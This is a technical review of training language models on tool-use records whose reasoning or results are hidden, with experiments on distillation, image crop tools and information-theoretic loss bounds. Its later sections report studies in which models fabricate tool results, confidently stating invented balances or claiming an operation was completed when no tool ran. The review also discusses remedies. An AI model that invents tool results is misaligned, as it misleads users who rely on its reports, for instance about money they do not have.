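Companies that sell access to leading models often hide the models' reasoning and show only their actions, so a developer training a smaller model on these records has the tool calls but not the reasoning behind them. The argument about dependent text also applies to these calls. A call to multiply 37 by 48 is hard to predict without working out that the price must be multiplied by the quantity, so the call serves as a training label for that missing reasoning.

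In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested how much a smaller model could learn this way. Privileged information is help that a model receives only during training. Here it came from records of successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, and took one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the smaller model wrote after reading the record.

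In their main method, called π-Distill, one model plays two roles. As the teacher it attempts a task with the privileged information in its prompt, and as the student it has to manage without. Training maximises

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}$$

The teacher's term rewards successful attempts and penalizes straying too far from what the student would write. The student's term makes the teacher's successful attempts more likely when the privileged information is absent. The setting $\alpha$ controls the relative weight of the two terms. In a second method, on-policy self-distillation, the student makes the attempts, and training penalizes it for departing from the teacher's probabilities.

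The tests were TravelPlanner, where a model plans trips under constraints, and the retail part of τ-Bench, where it handles shoppers' requests. The figures below are success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | What it used from the larger model | TravelPlanner (%) | Retail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 27.5 | 23.9 |
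| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Actions | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Actions and reasoning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Actions | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, best setting for each test | Actions | 44.1 | 31.1 |

The larger model scored 45.0% and 51.3%. With actions alone, the small model nearly caught up on travel planning but remained far behind in retail. π-Distill also beat the standard method that had access to the reasoning. Choosing the best setting for each test slightly inflates π-Distill's results, but with this model it scored higher on both tests at all three values of $\alpha$.

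In the study's simplest comparison, which used no privileged prompts, Penaloza and colleagues fine-tuned models on the larger model's records with the reasoning either left in or removed. Removing it is close to redaction. Before any reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.5% of retail tasks with the reasoning and 12.8% without it, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family did slightly better without it (15.2% against 12.4%). A third model, from a different family, had solved no tasks before training, and it scored 15.2% with the reasoning and 0.7% without it. It seems that actions can substitute for the missing reasoning only if a model can already produce some reasoning that leads to them.

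Nobody checked whether the student's reasoning resembles the larger model's. The student may well have learned a different way to reach the same actions, since training didn't require the reasoning to match. It was also rewarded for finishing the task, so the actions were not the only training signal.

This study hides reasoning but leaves the tools running. The student calls the tools and reads their results in both training and testing. The study supports the general claim that training on later text can teach a model to supply what was removed from earlier in the text, but it can't show that the student learned to compute any tool's results itself.

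### Removing a tool's own result

The best comparison for evidence about tools comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on spatial tasks in several ways and tested them without tools. Their test has 516 questions with six possible answers each, so guessing would score about 17%.

| What the model trained on | Tool-free score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 35.3 |
| Tool calls, with results readable but unscored | 42.2 |
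| The question and final answer only | 52.7 |
| The tools' findings written out as reasoning | 71.1 |

Training on the final answer alone is the extreme form of redaction, since it removes the calls, the results and the reasoning. It raised tool-free ability by 17.4 points, about two and a half times the 6.9 points from loss masking, as the argument from dependent text predicts. But the researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning with no tools at any stage, and it also scored 52.7%. The final answers alone can therefore explain the gain, and they would have been available without the tools. In the shop's record, by contrast, the total exists only because the calculator supplied the product.

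Writing out the findings raised the score much further. It gives the model a direct label for each result, such as where an object is or how far away, instead of one answer at the end. To check whether the model had also learned to do the tools' work, Zhou and colleagues asked it to produce their outputs unaided, including outlines and distances in metres, and scored how close it came on a scale of 0 to 100. During the last stage of their full method, this output score rose from 45.6 to 61.6, while the tool-free test score rose from 40.1% to 74.0%. Better guessing on multiple-choice questions would not explain the improvement in the outputs.

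Cui and colleagues used tool withdrawal to hide the results themselves. They tested their model without tools on questions that a model trained without tools still got wrong, counting only those whose answers were visible in the picture as the model received it. During reinforcement learning, their full method used the hidden results both to score the model's own version of each result and to show how the model would have continued if it had seen the real one. The model could answer 42% of the questions with the full method, but only 16% when both uses were removed.

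Ordinary reinforcement learning with tools, where the results stayed readable, ended at 0.14. The two experiments differed in other respects, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but hiding the results seems to have achieved little when correct final answers were the only reward. Such a reward is a much weaker label than the shop's 1791, because it indicates only whether a whole attempt succeeded, and only after the model has written it, while a redacted record supplies the correct number every time. In a separate test, Cui's group kept both uses of the hidden results but changed the earlier fine-tuning so that it no longer trained the model to predict the tools' results word for word. The share fell to 0.18, almost as low as without those two uses.

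## The case that the text of the tool call matters more than the result

Some researchers argue that training on tool use mostly teaches a model where to look and what to request, and that the model learns this from the text it writes before any result arrives. If they are right, hiding the result during training should change little.

The evidence comes from models that crop and enlarge parts of a picture they already have in full. The text around a call's coordinates usually states what the crop is meant to show, such as a handbag in the lower left corner.

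### Training without the crops

Shao and colleagues tested this idea most directly with their placeholder method, TextCall. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, on the same trajectories, one with the enlarged crops and one with placeholders. Removing the crops from a model already trained with them would be a less clean test, since its score might fall only because it had learned to expect them.

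They ran the comparison once by training a small set of added weights on 9,500 trajectories, and once by training the full model on 65,000. Their six main tests cover fine detail in large photographs, general visual reasoning and spatial relations. One of them, V*, has 191 questions about small objects.

| Training | How the model answered | V* (%) | Mean of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Directly, without tools | 80.63 | 73.9 |
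| None | With crops | 62.83 | 60.8 |
| 9,500 trajectories | With crops | 71.73 | 64.4 |
| 9,500 trajectories | With placeholders | 76.96 | 68.6 |
| 65,000 trajectories | With crops | 78.53 | 69.8 |
| 65,000 trajectories | With placeholders | 78.01 | 71.2 |

After the larger training run, the placeholder model scored 1.39 points higher on the six-test mean than the model trained with crops, but answered one fewer question correctly on V*. After the smaller run, it answered ten more V* questions correctly. On these tests, a model trained without the crops does about as well as one trained with them, or better.

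But the untrained model did better than either trained model when it answered directly. The tool-using format lowered its V* score by 18 points, and most of the improvement from training made up for that drop. Since neither kind of training raised the model above its starting ability on average, the similar scores are weak evidence that it learned a new skill, and it may never have needed the crops.

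One additional test, CharXiv, does show a clear gain on questions about charts from scientific papers. The untrained model scored 22.0% when answering directly. After the larger training run, the score was 39.8% with crops and 41.9% with placeholders, so the model learned something useful even with the images hidden. On ChartQA, another chart test, the same two trained models scored 64.5% and 66.2%, down from the untrained model's 86.4%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the questions and final answers, which would help to show where the CharXiv gain came from.

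The placeholder trajectories also kept the dependent text, so equal scores could mean that the model learned to do without the enlargement, as the argument for absorption predicts, or that it could already do without it. The untrained model's 80.63% on V* favours the second explanation.

### Reinforcement learning with and without crops

Shao and colleagues then gave both larger models the same reinforcement learning. Correct answers earned 80% of the reward and correct formatting the other 20%, with nothing extra for using a tool. The model that received crops had stopped calling the tool by step 300. Its rate of tool use was still 0% at step 800, when the placeholder model was writing calls on 75% of questions.

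The researchers suggest that the first model learned it could get about as much reward by answering directly, in fewer steps. That would fit the view that the crops added little. The placeholder model's continued calling is less clearly an advantage, since its calls returned no information. It scored higher than the first model on V* (81.7% to 75.4%) but lower on HR-Bench-4K, another test of fine detail (73.9% to 76.6%). Reinforcement learning also lowered its six-test mean from 71.2% to 69.3%, mainly because its score on a test of three-dimensional spatial relations fell from 73.7% to 56.8%.

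The placeholder model's behaviour was not very stable either. It stopped writing calls around step 200, then recovered, and its rate of tool use fell from 83% to 75% between steps 700 and 800, so a longer run might have ended differently.

### What the call text gives away

To find out how much information the calls contain, Shao and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to answer the questions from 1,000 of the training trajectories, and varied what it could see. The call text consisted of the first block of reasoning and the cropping code, without any results or the final answer.

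| What Gemini 3 Flash saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The question | 51.2 |
| The question and the picture | 73.5 |
| The question and the call text | 73.1 |
| The question, the picture and the call text | 79.4 |

The call text was as useful as the picture, but the two were not completely interchangeable. The model answered 10.7% of the questions correctly only with the picture and 10.3% only with the call text.

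The picture in this audit was the original, however, not the enlarged crop, so the audit shows that the call text can stand in for the whole picture but doesn't test what a crop would add. The model also wrote its reasoning while looking at the picture, so the call text may describe what is there as well as where to look. The researchers checked the code for the final answer and found it in only 5 of the 1,000 samples, but they report no such check of the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a white helmet, Gemini 3 Flash can give the helmet's colour without using the coordinates.

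When a trained model is in use, it doesn't get this help, because it has to write the call text itself. Any information about the picture in that text must come from the model's own view of the picture.

### Emptying and scrambling the calls

If the benefit comes from the text of the call, removing that text from the training records should make the model perform worse. Shao and colleagues tested this on the 9,500 placeholder trajectories by deleting the reasoning, the code or both. They replaced deleted code with a command that does nothing. They then tested the resulting models on V*, HR-Bench-4K and CV-Bench-2D, which covers spatial relations and counting.

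| What remained in the calls | V* (%) | HR-Bench-4K (%) | CV-Bench-2D (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 76.96 | 71.50 | 70.93 | 73.13 |
| Reasoning only | 67.02 | 72.12 | 59.81 | 66.32 |
| Code only | 64.92 | 65.50 | 55.08 | 61.83 |
| Neither ("skeleton only") | 79.06 | 72.62 | 63.21 | 71.63 |

Deleting either the reasoning or the code lowered scores by 7 to 11 points on average, but deleting both lowered them by only 1.5 points. The model trained on empty calls did better than the full version on two of the three tests. The researchers take the larger drops as a sign that both parts matter, but if each part taught the model something, deleting both should have lowered scores the most. It seems more likely that half-empty calls themselves lower scores, for instance by training the model to write crop commands without working out what they are for.

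Shao and colleagues say the skeleton version scored high because it learned nothing from the calls and fell back on its original ability to answer directly. That is plausible, but it could also explain much of the full version's score. The untrained model, answering directly, averaged 75.8% on these three tests, higher than any of the four. The full calls clearly beat the empty ones only on CV-Bench-2D, by nearly eight points, and even there the full version scored below the untrained model's 75.5%.

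Another experiment bears on whether the calls teach a model where to look. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, on 3,317 records with either the correct crop coordinates or coordinates shuffled between records, so they pointed to the wrong places. Averaged over four tests and three training runs, the models scored 78.3% with correct coordinates and 78.6% with shuffled ones. A version trained without coordinates scored 77.9%. When they repeated the comparison with the older model on the 9,500 trajectories, it scored 64.1% with correct coordinates and 64.8% with shuffled ones.

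Models trained on wrong crop locations thus did as well as models trained on correct ones. The researchers suggest that writing a crop command prompts a model to choose a region before it continues, whatever coordinates its training data contained. They add that correct coordinates may matter much more in earlier training, when a model first learns what coordinates mean. All these models answered directly in the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately they would have placed crops with a working tool.

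The group also tried a different tool, an image generator that fills gaps in a picture puzzle. Across the training checkpoints they kept, accuracy averaged 41.1% with placeholders and 41.2% with generated images. There were only 50 puzzles, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current tests of this kind. Their main results come from one base model, one collection of trajectories, one random seed and one pass of reinforcement learning. They expect that returned images might matter for tasks such as mentally folding or rotating an object, or comparing small differences that are hard to put into words.

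### Spoiling the crops in finished models

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the crops given to two already trained models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops with random noise changed the models' V* scores by −0.52 and +0.55 points, or about one question each. Putting mistakes into the models' written reasoning instead lowered the scores by 13.09 and 8.20 points.

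The two interventions are not equally severe, because a mistake in the reasoning can point the model to a wrong answer, whereas noise only takes information away. Liu and colleagues also kept the written reasoning fixed when they changed the crops, so in a record with several calls, the model could still answer from a description of what an earlier crop had shown. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) gives another reason why noise may do so little harm. It reports that the same two models usually claim to see the target even when the returned image is plain grey or black.

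The result doesn't hold in general for models that use crops. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop with one from elsewhere in the picture and let six models continue.

| Model | V* with the right crops (%) | V* with wrong crops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 |
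| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

The last three models often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the call limit. Mini-o3 reached it on 85% of questions. Unfinished attempts therefore account for some of the drop in accuracy, but accuracy was still well below normal when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit.

They also measured how much of a call's benefit comes from the returned image. At each call, they stopped the model and measured the gap between the probability it gave the right answer and the probability it gave the most likely wrong one. They did this before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a crop from elsewhere. For DeepEyes, the gap widened by 0.41 with the real crop and by 0.36 with the irrelevant one, so most of the benefit came from making the call. For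 Qwen3-VL-8B, it widened by 0.20 with the real crop and by 0.001 with the irrelevant one, so almost all of the benefit came from the image.

How much the result matters also depends on the questions. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as the title of one book in a full bookcase, and checked that a viewer could not find the answers at a glance. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56.0% correctly with working crops and 12.0% when black images replaced them. On V*, black images lowered its score only from 97.4% to 84.3%.

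A crop is hard to replace when the model's first view of the picture is too coarse to contain the detail, because training can't recover what the model can't see. The six main tests in the placeholder study seem to contain few such cases, given how well the untrained model did without tools. Chen and colleagues used models that expected real crops, so the unfamiliar black images may have caused part of the drop. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 16.3% on their questions without any tools, which suggests that it needed the enlarged crops.

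### How much of the gain needs the tool

Reinforcement learning with a crop tool often raises a model's scores considerably. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of the rise depends on the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions, rewarded only correct answers, and let the models see the crops. At regular intervals during training, they tested each model on six sets of questions, with and without the tool.

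Let $A_{\text{with}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the two accuracies at step $t$, and let $G(t)$ be the first minus the second. The gain with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

$$A_{\text{with}}(t)-A_{\text{with}}(0) = \big[A_{\text{free}}(t)-A_{\text{free}}(0)\big] + \big[G(t)-G(0)\big]$$

The first part is the improvement in tool-free ability, and the second is the change in what the tool adds. The researchers summed the size of each part over all of training, counting falls as well as rises. The second part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, which is why they say over 70% of the learning is tool-free.

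| Model | Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | Without the tool | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | With the tool | 61.2 | 74.2 |

Most of both models' improvement was available with the tool switched off. From the start to the end of training, Qwen2.5-VL's score without the tool rose 64% as much as its score with the tool (the 70% figure is not a share of this final gain). Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the tool's contribution shrank from about 8 points to 5.

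A control experiment suggests that this gain did not come from absorbing the tool. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool at any stage. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% on the tool-free tests, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. Practice on questions with known answers was enough to produce the gain, as Zhou and colleagues also found with spatial tasks. The crops had added almost nothing to tool-free ability, so a developer who hid them would lose little and transfer little into the model.

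These figures depend on how the models are tested without the tool. When the researchers described the tool to the original models but forbade them to use it, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. They therefore left the description out of the tool-free test, because including it would have made the tool appear to contribute more than it did.

The models mostly learned how to avoid being misled by the tool. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer unaided, it answered wrongly 40% of the time before training and 4% after. On questions it could not answer unaided, its success rate after a call rose only from 10% to 13%. But the questions in this second group get harder as the model improves, and its success on the questions it had originally failed rose substantially.

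If tool training mainly taught a model where to look and what to ask, the model should show those skills on hard questions. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool before training and still failed after training, with or without the tool. The model made no tool call on 271 of them. The researchers checked 100 of those 271 and found that it should have called the tool on 82. It did call the tool on the other 99 questions, but it cropped the wrong part of the picture on 52 of them.

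## The case that removing results teaches the model to invent them

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the balance of a private account. The assistant looks it up, and a developer later redacts the record:

> [balance lookup: account 88213 → result removed] Your balance is 412 dollars.

The writer of this record had read the balance. The model can't see the balance or work it out, but training still pushes it to predict 412. If balances are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, the model's average loss on a new balance can't fall below 9.2. Its loss on "Your balance is" can fall almost to zero, because those words are the same in every record. The model therefore learns to follow the placeholder with a confident sentence and a plausible number, which has a one in ten thousand chance of being right. Such a number is a *fabricated result*, a value that the model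 states as a tool's result although no tool returned it.

### Imitating an author who knows more

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, describes this problem for any model that learns by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. If $x$ is what the expert writes and $h$ is a fact that only the expert can see, a model that imitates the expert perfectly will write $x$ with probability

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

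Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing what the expert would have written after observing it. In the bank example, the model picks a likely balance and reports it as if it had looked it up. Gao stresses that nothing in the answer marks the number as a guess.

The argument also covers facts that the model could work out in principle. In Gao's example, an expert who is good at mental arithmetic seldom needs a calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic will copy this habit and use the calculator too rarely. By the same reasoning, a model that can't multiply may learn to guess totals from the shop's redacted record.

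A guess can cause further errors once the model has written it down. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show only the expert's choice and the outcome. When the model has to choose, it can only pick at random, but it then predicts the prize with certainty, because the chosen box held the prize in every record. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

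The correct prediction uses the probabilities from before the choice:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

Here $\theta$ is the prize's position, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means the model chose box $a$ itself instead of watching the expert choose it. A model makes the same mistake if it writes "Your balance is 412 dollars" and then assures the customer that a 400-dollar payment will clear. In its training records, every stated balance came from an author who had read it.

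The paper's remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert say what it should have done. A fixed set of records can't provide this feedback, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such records as an open problem. They also note that the error becomes negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Loss masking leaves the balance readable, so it avoids most of the problem that redaction creates.

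*What Broke & Why* traces the habit of inventing results to training on readable ones, and adds that the loss keeps falling smoothly while the habit forms. Whether the results are removed or readable, the model is trained to produce a value that only the tool could supply.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

The closest experiment on facts involves no tools. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions about people, places and organisations. They first asked the model each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained it on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

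The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the model's best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and answered other questions less accurately. A simple formula fitted the percentage of correct answers well:

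$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, it scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that the training set didn't contain.

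An unknown fact is like the hidden balance, because the answer is neither in the question nor in the model's weights. But the model may have given more wrong answers either because it learned to answer without having the information, as Gao's argument implies, or because the new facts disrupted old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) favors the second explanation. In its experiment, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but stayed level when the training set contained no new facts. Either explanation would fit this pattern, but only the first gives a reason to expect the model to invent a balance for a new customer.

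*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces this effect and cites studies that found it in long answers and in general instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. If training on redacted bank records had that effect, one customer's real balance could appear in an answer to another customer.

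In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the guessing explanation more directly. They proposed that a model can't easily learn the separate answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns the single distribution of answers that minimizes total loss across them, which they call a "blind guess". They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C as the test questions became less familiar. When the training answers covered all four letters evenly, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

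For the bank's model, the blind guess would follow the spread of balances in its training records. The best experimental support for the argument comes from questions that had no tool calls or placeholders.

### Copying a better-informed teacher's confidence

If Gao is right, the model will also copy the author's confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in mathematics. On 100 difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per answer, compared with 8.8 times when the prompt included the full solution.

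The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. The copy trained on answers written without the solution scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on answers written with it scored 20.2%. Every training answer was correct, so mistakes in the answers can't explain the drop. Their length might explain it, because answers written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the others, and the copy trained on them may have learned to stop reasoning too early. Either way, that copy learned a way of writing that worked only for an author who had seen the solution.

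*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) similarly reports that training a student to match a better-informed teacher made it express uncertainty much less, though it could still carry out individual steps about as well as before. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, the risk grows the more the extra information presupposes the solution. The bank's record is an extreme case because the hidden information is the whole answer.

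A model that writes training attempts using information the student lacks may not call the tool at all. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model hints taken from another model's solutions to customer-service tasks. The model made no tool call in 33% of attempts when the hints included the other model's actions, tool results and reasoning. It often told the customer that an operation was complete when nothing had happened. Of 130 attempts without a call, 116 quoted an order number or price from the hint. A student trained on such attempts would see specific values that no tool call had returned.

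Developers can guard against this. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company that also shows a model hints while it writes training records. The developers replace numbers and dates in the hint's reasoning with placeholders and reject any record in which the model copied from the hint instead of using its tools. The placeholders make invented results less likely because the model can find the missing values only by using its tools.

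Some evidence also suggests that students don't always pick up the habit. Penaloza and colleagues counted how often their student's attempts on τ-Bench leaked the teacher's hidden information, and found no increase during training. But that student's tools stayed on, so it could get each value from a tool instead of inventing it.

### What finished models do when a result is missing

Current evidence on fabricated results comes mostly from tests of finished models. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood test. They made the model call the tool, then returned something unusable every time, including on retries. Their main analysis covers 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. A larger model from the same family judged the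 answers.

The table gives the percentage of dishonest answers under two prompts, one with no mention of relying on tools and one with an instruction to base the answer on the tool's result. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for declining. Under the second prompt, almost all the dishonest answers presented an unsupported value without a warning.

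| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt (%) | Told to rely on the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| A corrupted value | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| A reply without the necessary field | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| An empty reply | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| A reply cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| A server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |

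The model almost always admitted the failure when the tool reported an error. The dishonest answers came when the tool reported success but supplied no usable value, and a redaction mark was the worst case. This is worrying for anyone who plans to train on placeholders, but in the 45.3%, Sethi and colleagues count "The current balance is [REDACTED]" as a fabrication, along with invented figures such as 4,182.30 dollars. The redacted answer is useless to the customer, but only an invented figure could lead them to spend money they don't have.

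In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The share of attempts in which a model reported results without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are minimums, because the automatic check missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

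The test software caused much of this. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and ended the attempt before the tool could run. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 attempts in which no tool ran. Switching Qwen2.5-14B to its built-in calling format raised the share of attempts in which it made tool calls from 61% to 93.5%.

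The models still wrote an answer before they had a result. A redacted record follows the same order if the developer deletes the result without leaving a placeholder. Training on many such records could plausibly strengthen the habit, but Gurram didn't test how the models acquired it.

None of these studies shows that removing results from training data causes a model to invent them. Sethi and colleagues trained no models, and Gurram tested models whose training records are mostly private. Gekhman's and Kang's groups controlled the training, but their training data involved no tools. Fabrication also has other causes. The Countdown model that wrote 17 when its calculator gave no reply had trained with readable results. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tool data, made a model more likely to hallucinate tool use, whether it had no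 tools or only irrelevant ones. To show that redaction is a cause, an experimenter would need to train two copies of a model on the same records, one with the results and one without, and count how often each invents a value when the tool fails.

### Placeholders and honest endings

One reply is that a placeholder limits the damage. The model learns to guess after "[result removed]", but in normal use it sees a real result there instead. If it still reads real results correctly, it may never guess in normal use. However, real systems also hide private fields behind marks such as "[REDACTED]", which might trigger the same guessing, so a developer should probably choose a placeholder that no real tool returns. Neither the reply nor this precaution has direct experimental support yet.

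The other reply is to change the ending of the record. The developer knows which result is missing, so they can replace the sentence about 412 dollars with "The lookup returned no balance, so I can't tell you what it is." Gekhman and colleagues tried the equivalent with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers for those facts with "I don't know."

| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Questions answered (%) | Accuracy on those answered (%) |
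|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 5–10 | 100.0 | 43.0 |
| The true answers | 50 | 100.0 | 38.8 |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 55.6 | 61.8 |

After the shorter training, wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model declined some questions it would otherwise have got right. Extending the training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

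Kang and colleagues trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and another with the same number of those answers placed at random. Only the first said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. For tool records, this suggests that the answer should admit not knowing when the result is missing and stay unchanged when the result is readable.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to admit ignorance if the reward makes doing so worthwhile. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right earned $5p-3$ points on average. When declining also lost 3 points, guessing was never worse, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored zero, it was the better choice whenever $p$ was below 0.6, and the model increasingly declined. A reward given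 only for correct final answers also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as an honest refusal. Rewarding a model for coming close to the hidden result, as Cui and colleagues did with image tools, would reward the bank's model for producing plausible balances.

Even without training, an instruction can prevent most fabricated results. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded before giving its answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. It seems the model could usually detect an unusable result but needed an accepted way to report it. Sethi and colleagues also suggest using the status line as a training target.

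An honest ending also removes the label that could have taught the model to compute the result. If the shop's record ended with "I couldn't get the product, so I can't give the total", it wouldn't train the model to output 1791. That is a second advantage for a developer who wants the model to keep using the calculator for multiplication. Teaching the model to multiply would require keeping the total in the record and accepting the risk that the model learns to guess it.

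## Whether the result can be worked out from what the model still sees

The shop's redacted record still contains 37 and 48, which are enough to work out 1776, but nothing in the bank's redacted record is enough to work out the balance of 412 dollars. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction, gives an exact condition for telling these cases apart.

### The lowest loss a model can reach

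In a randomly drawn record, let $X$ be the text the model can see, $R$ the tool's result and $A$ the text that comes later. The lowest average loss any model can reach in predicting $A$ from $X$ is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid X)$, which it reaches by using the true probabilities, $p(A\mid X)$. This entropy measures how uncertain $A$ remains to a reader who has seen $X$ and knows those probabilities.

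When the model can also read the result, the lowest loss is $H(A\mid X,R)$. The difference between the two is

$$H(A\mid X)-H(A\mid X,R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(A\mid X,R)}{p(A\mid X)}\right]=I(A;R\mid X)$$

and therefore

$$H(A\mid X)=H(A\mid X,R)+I(A;R\mid X)$$

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the loss that hiding the result adds for an ideal model. It is never negative, and it also equals

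$$I(A;R\mid X)=H(R\mid X)-H(R\mid X,A)$$

which is the uncertainty about the result before reading the later text, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

In the shop's record, $R$ is a function of $X$ because it is the product of the two numbers in $X$, so $H(R\mid X)$ is zero. Removing the 1776 therefore adds no loss for a model that multiplies correctly.

Now suppose a tool returns one of 1,000 equally likely door codes, and the next sentence repeats the code. Uncertainty about the code is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, before that sentence and zero after it. Hiding the code therefore adds about 10 bits of loss per record, or 6.9 in the natural-logarithm units used so far. No skill can reduce this loss on new records, and a model can get below it on records it has seen before only by memorising which code goes with which record.

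If the next sentence is "I have sent the code to your phone", the added loss is again zero, this time because the sentence is the same for every code. Knowing the code wouldn't help the model predict the sentence, so training doesn't push it to compute or guess the code. A sentence stating only that the code is even would fall in between, adding one bit.

### Training at the floor

Two papers derive the same added term for on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see a solution grades every word written by a copy that can't. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the copy without the solution does best by averaging the grading copy's predictions over all the solutions it might have seen. The remaining loss is exactly the mutual information.

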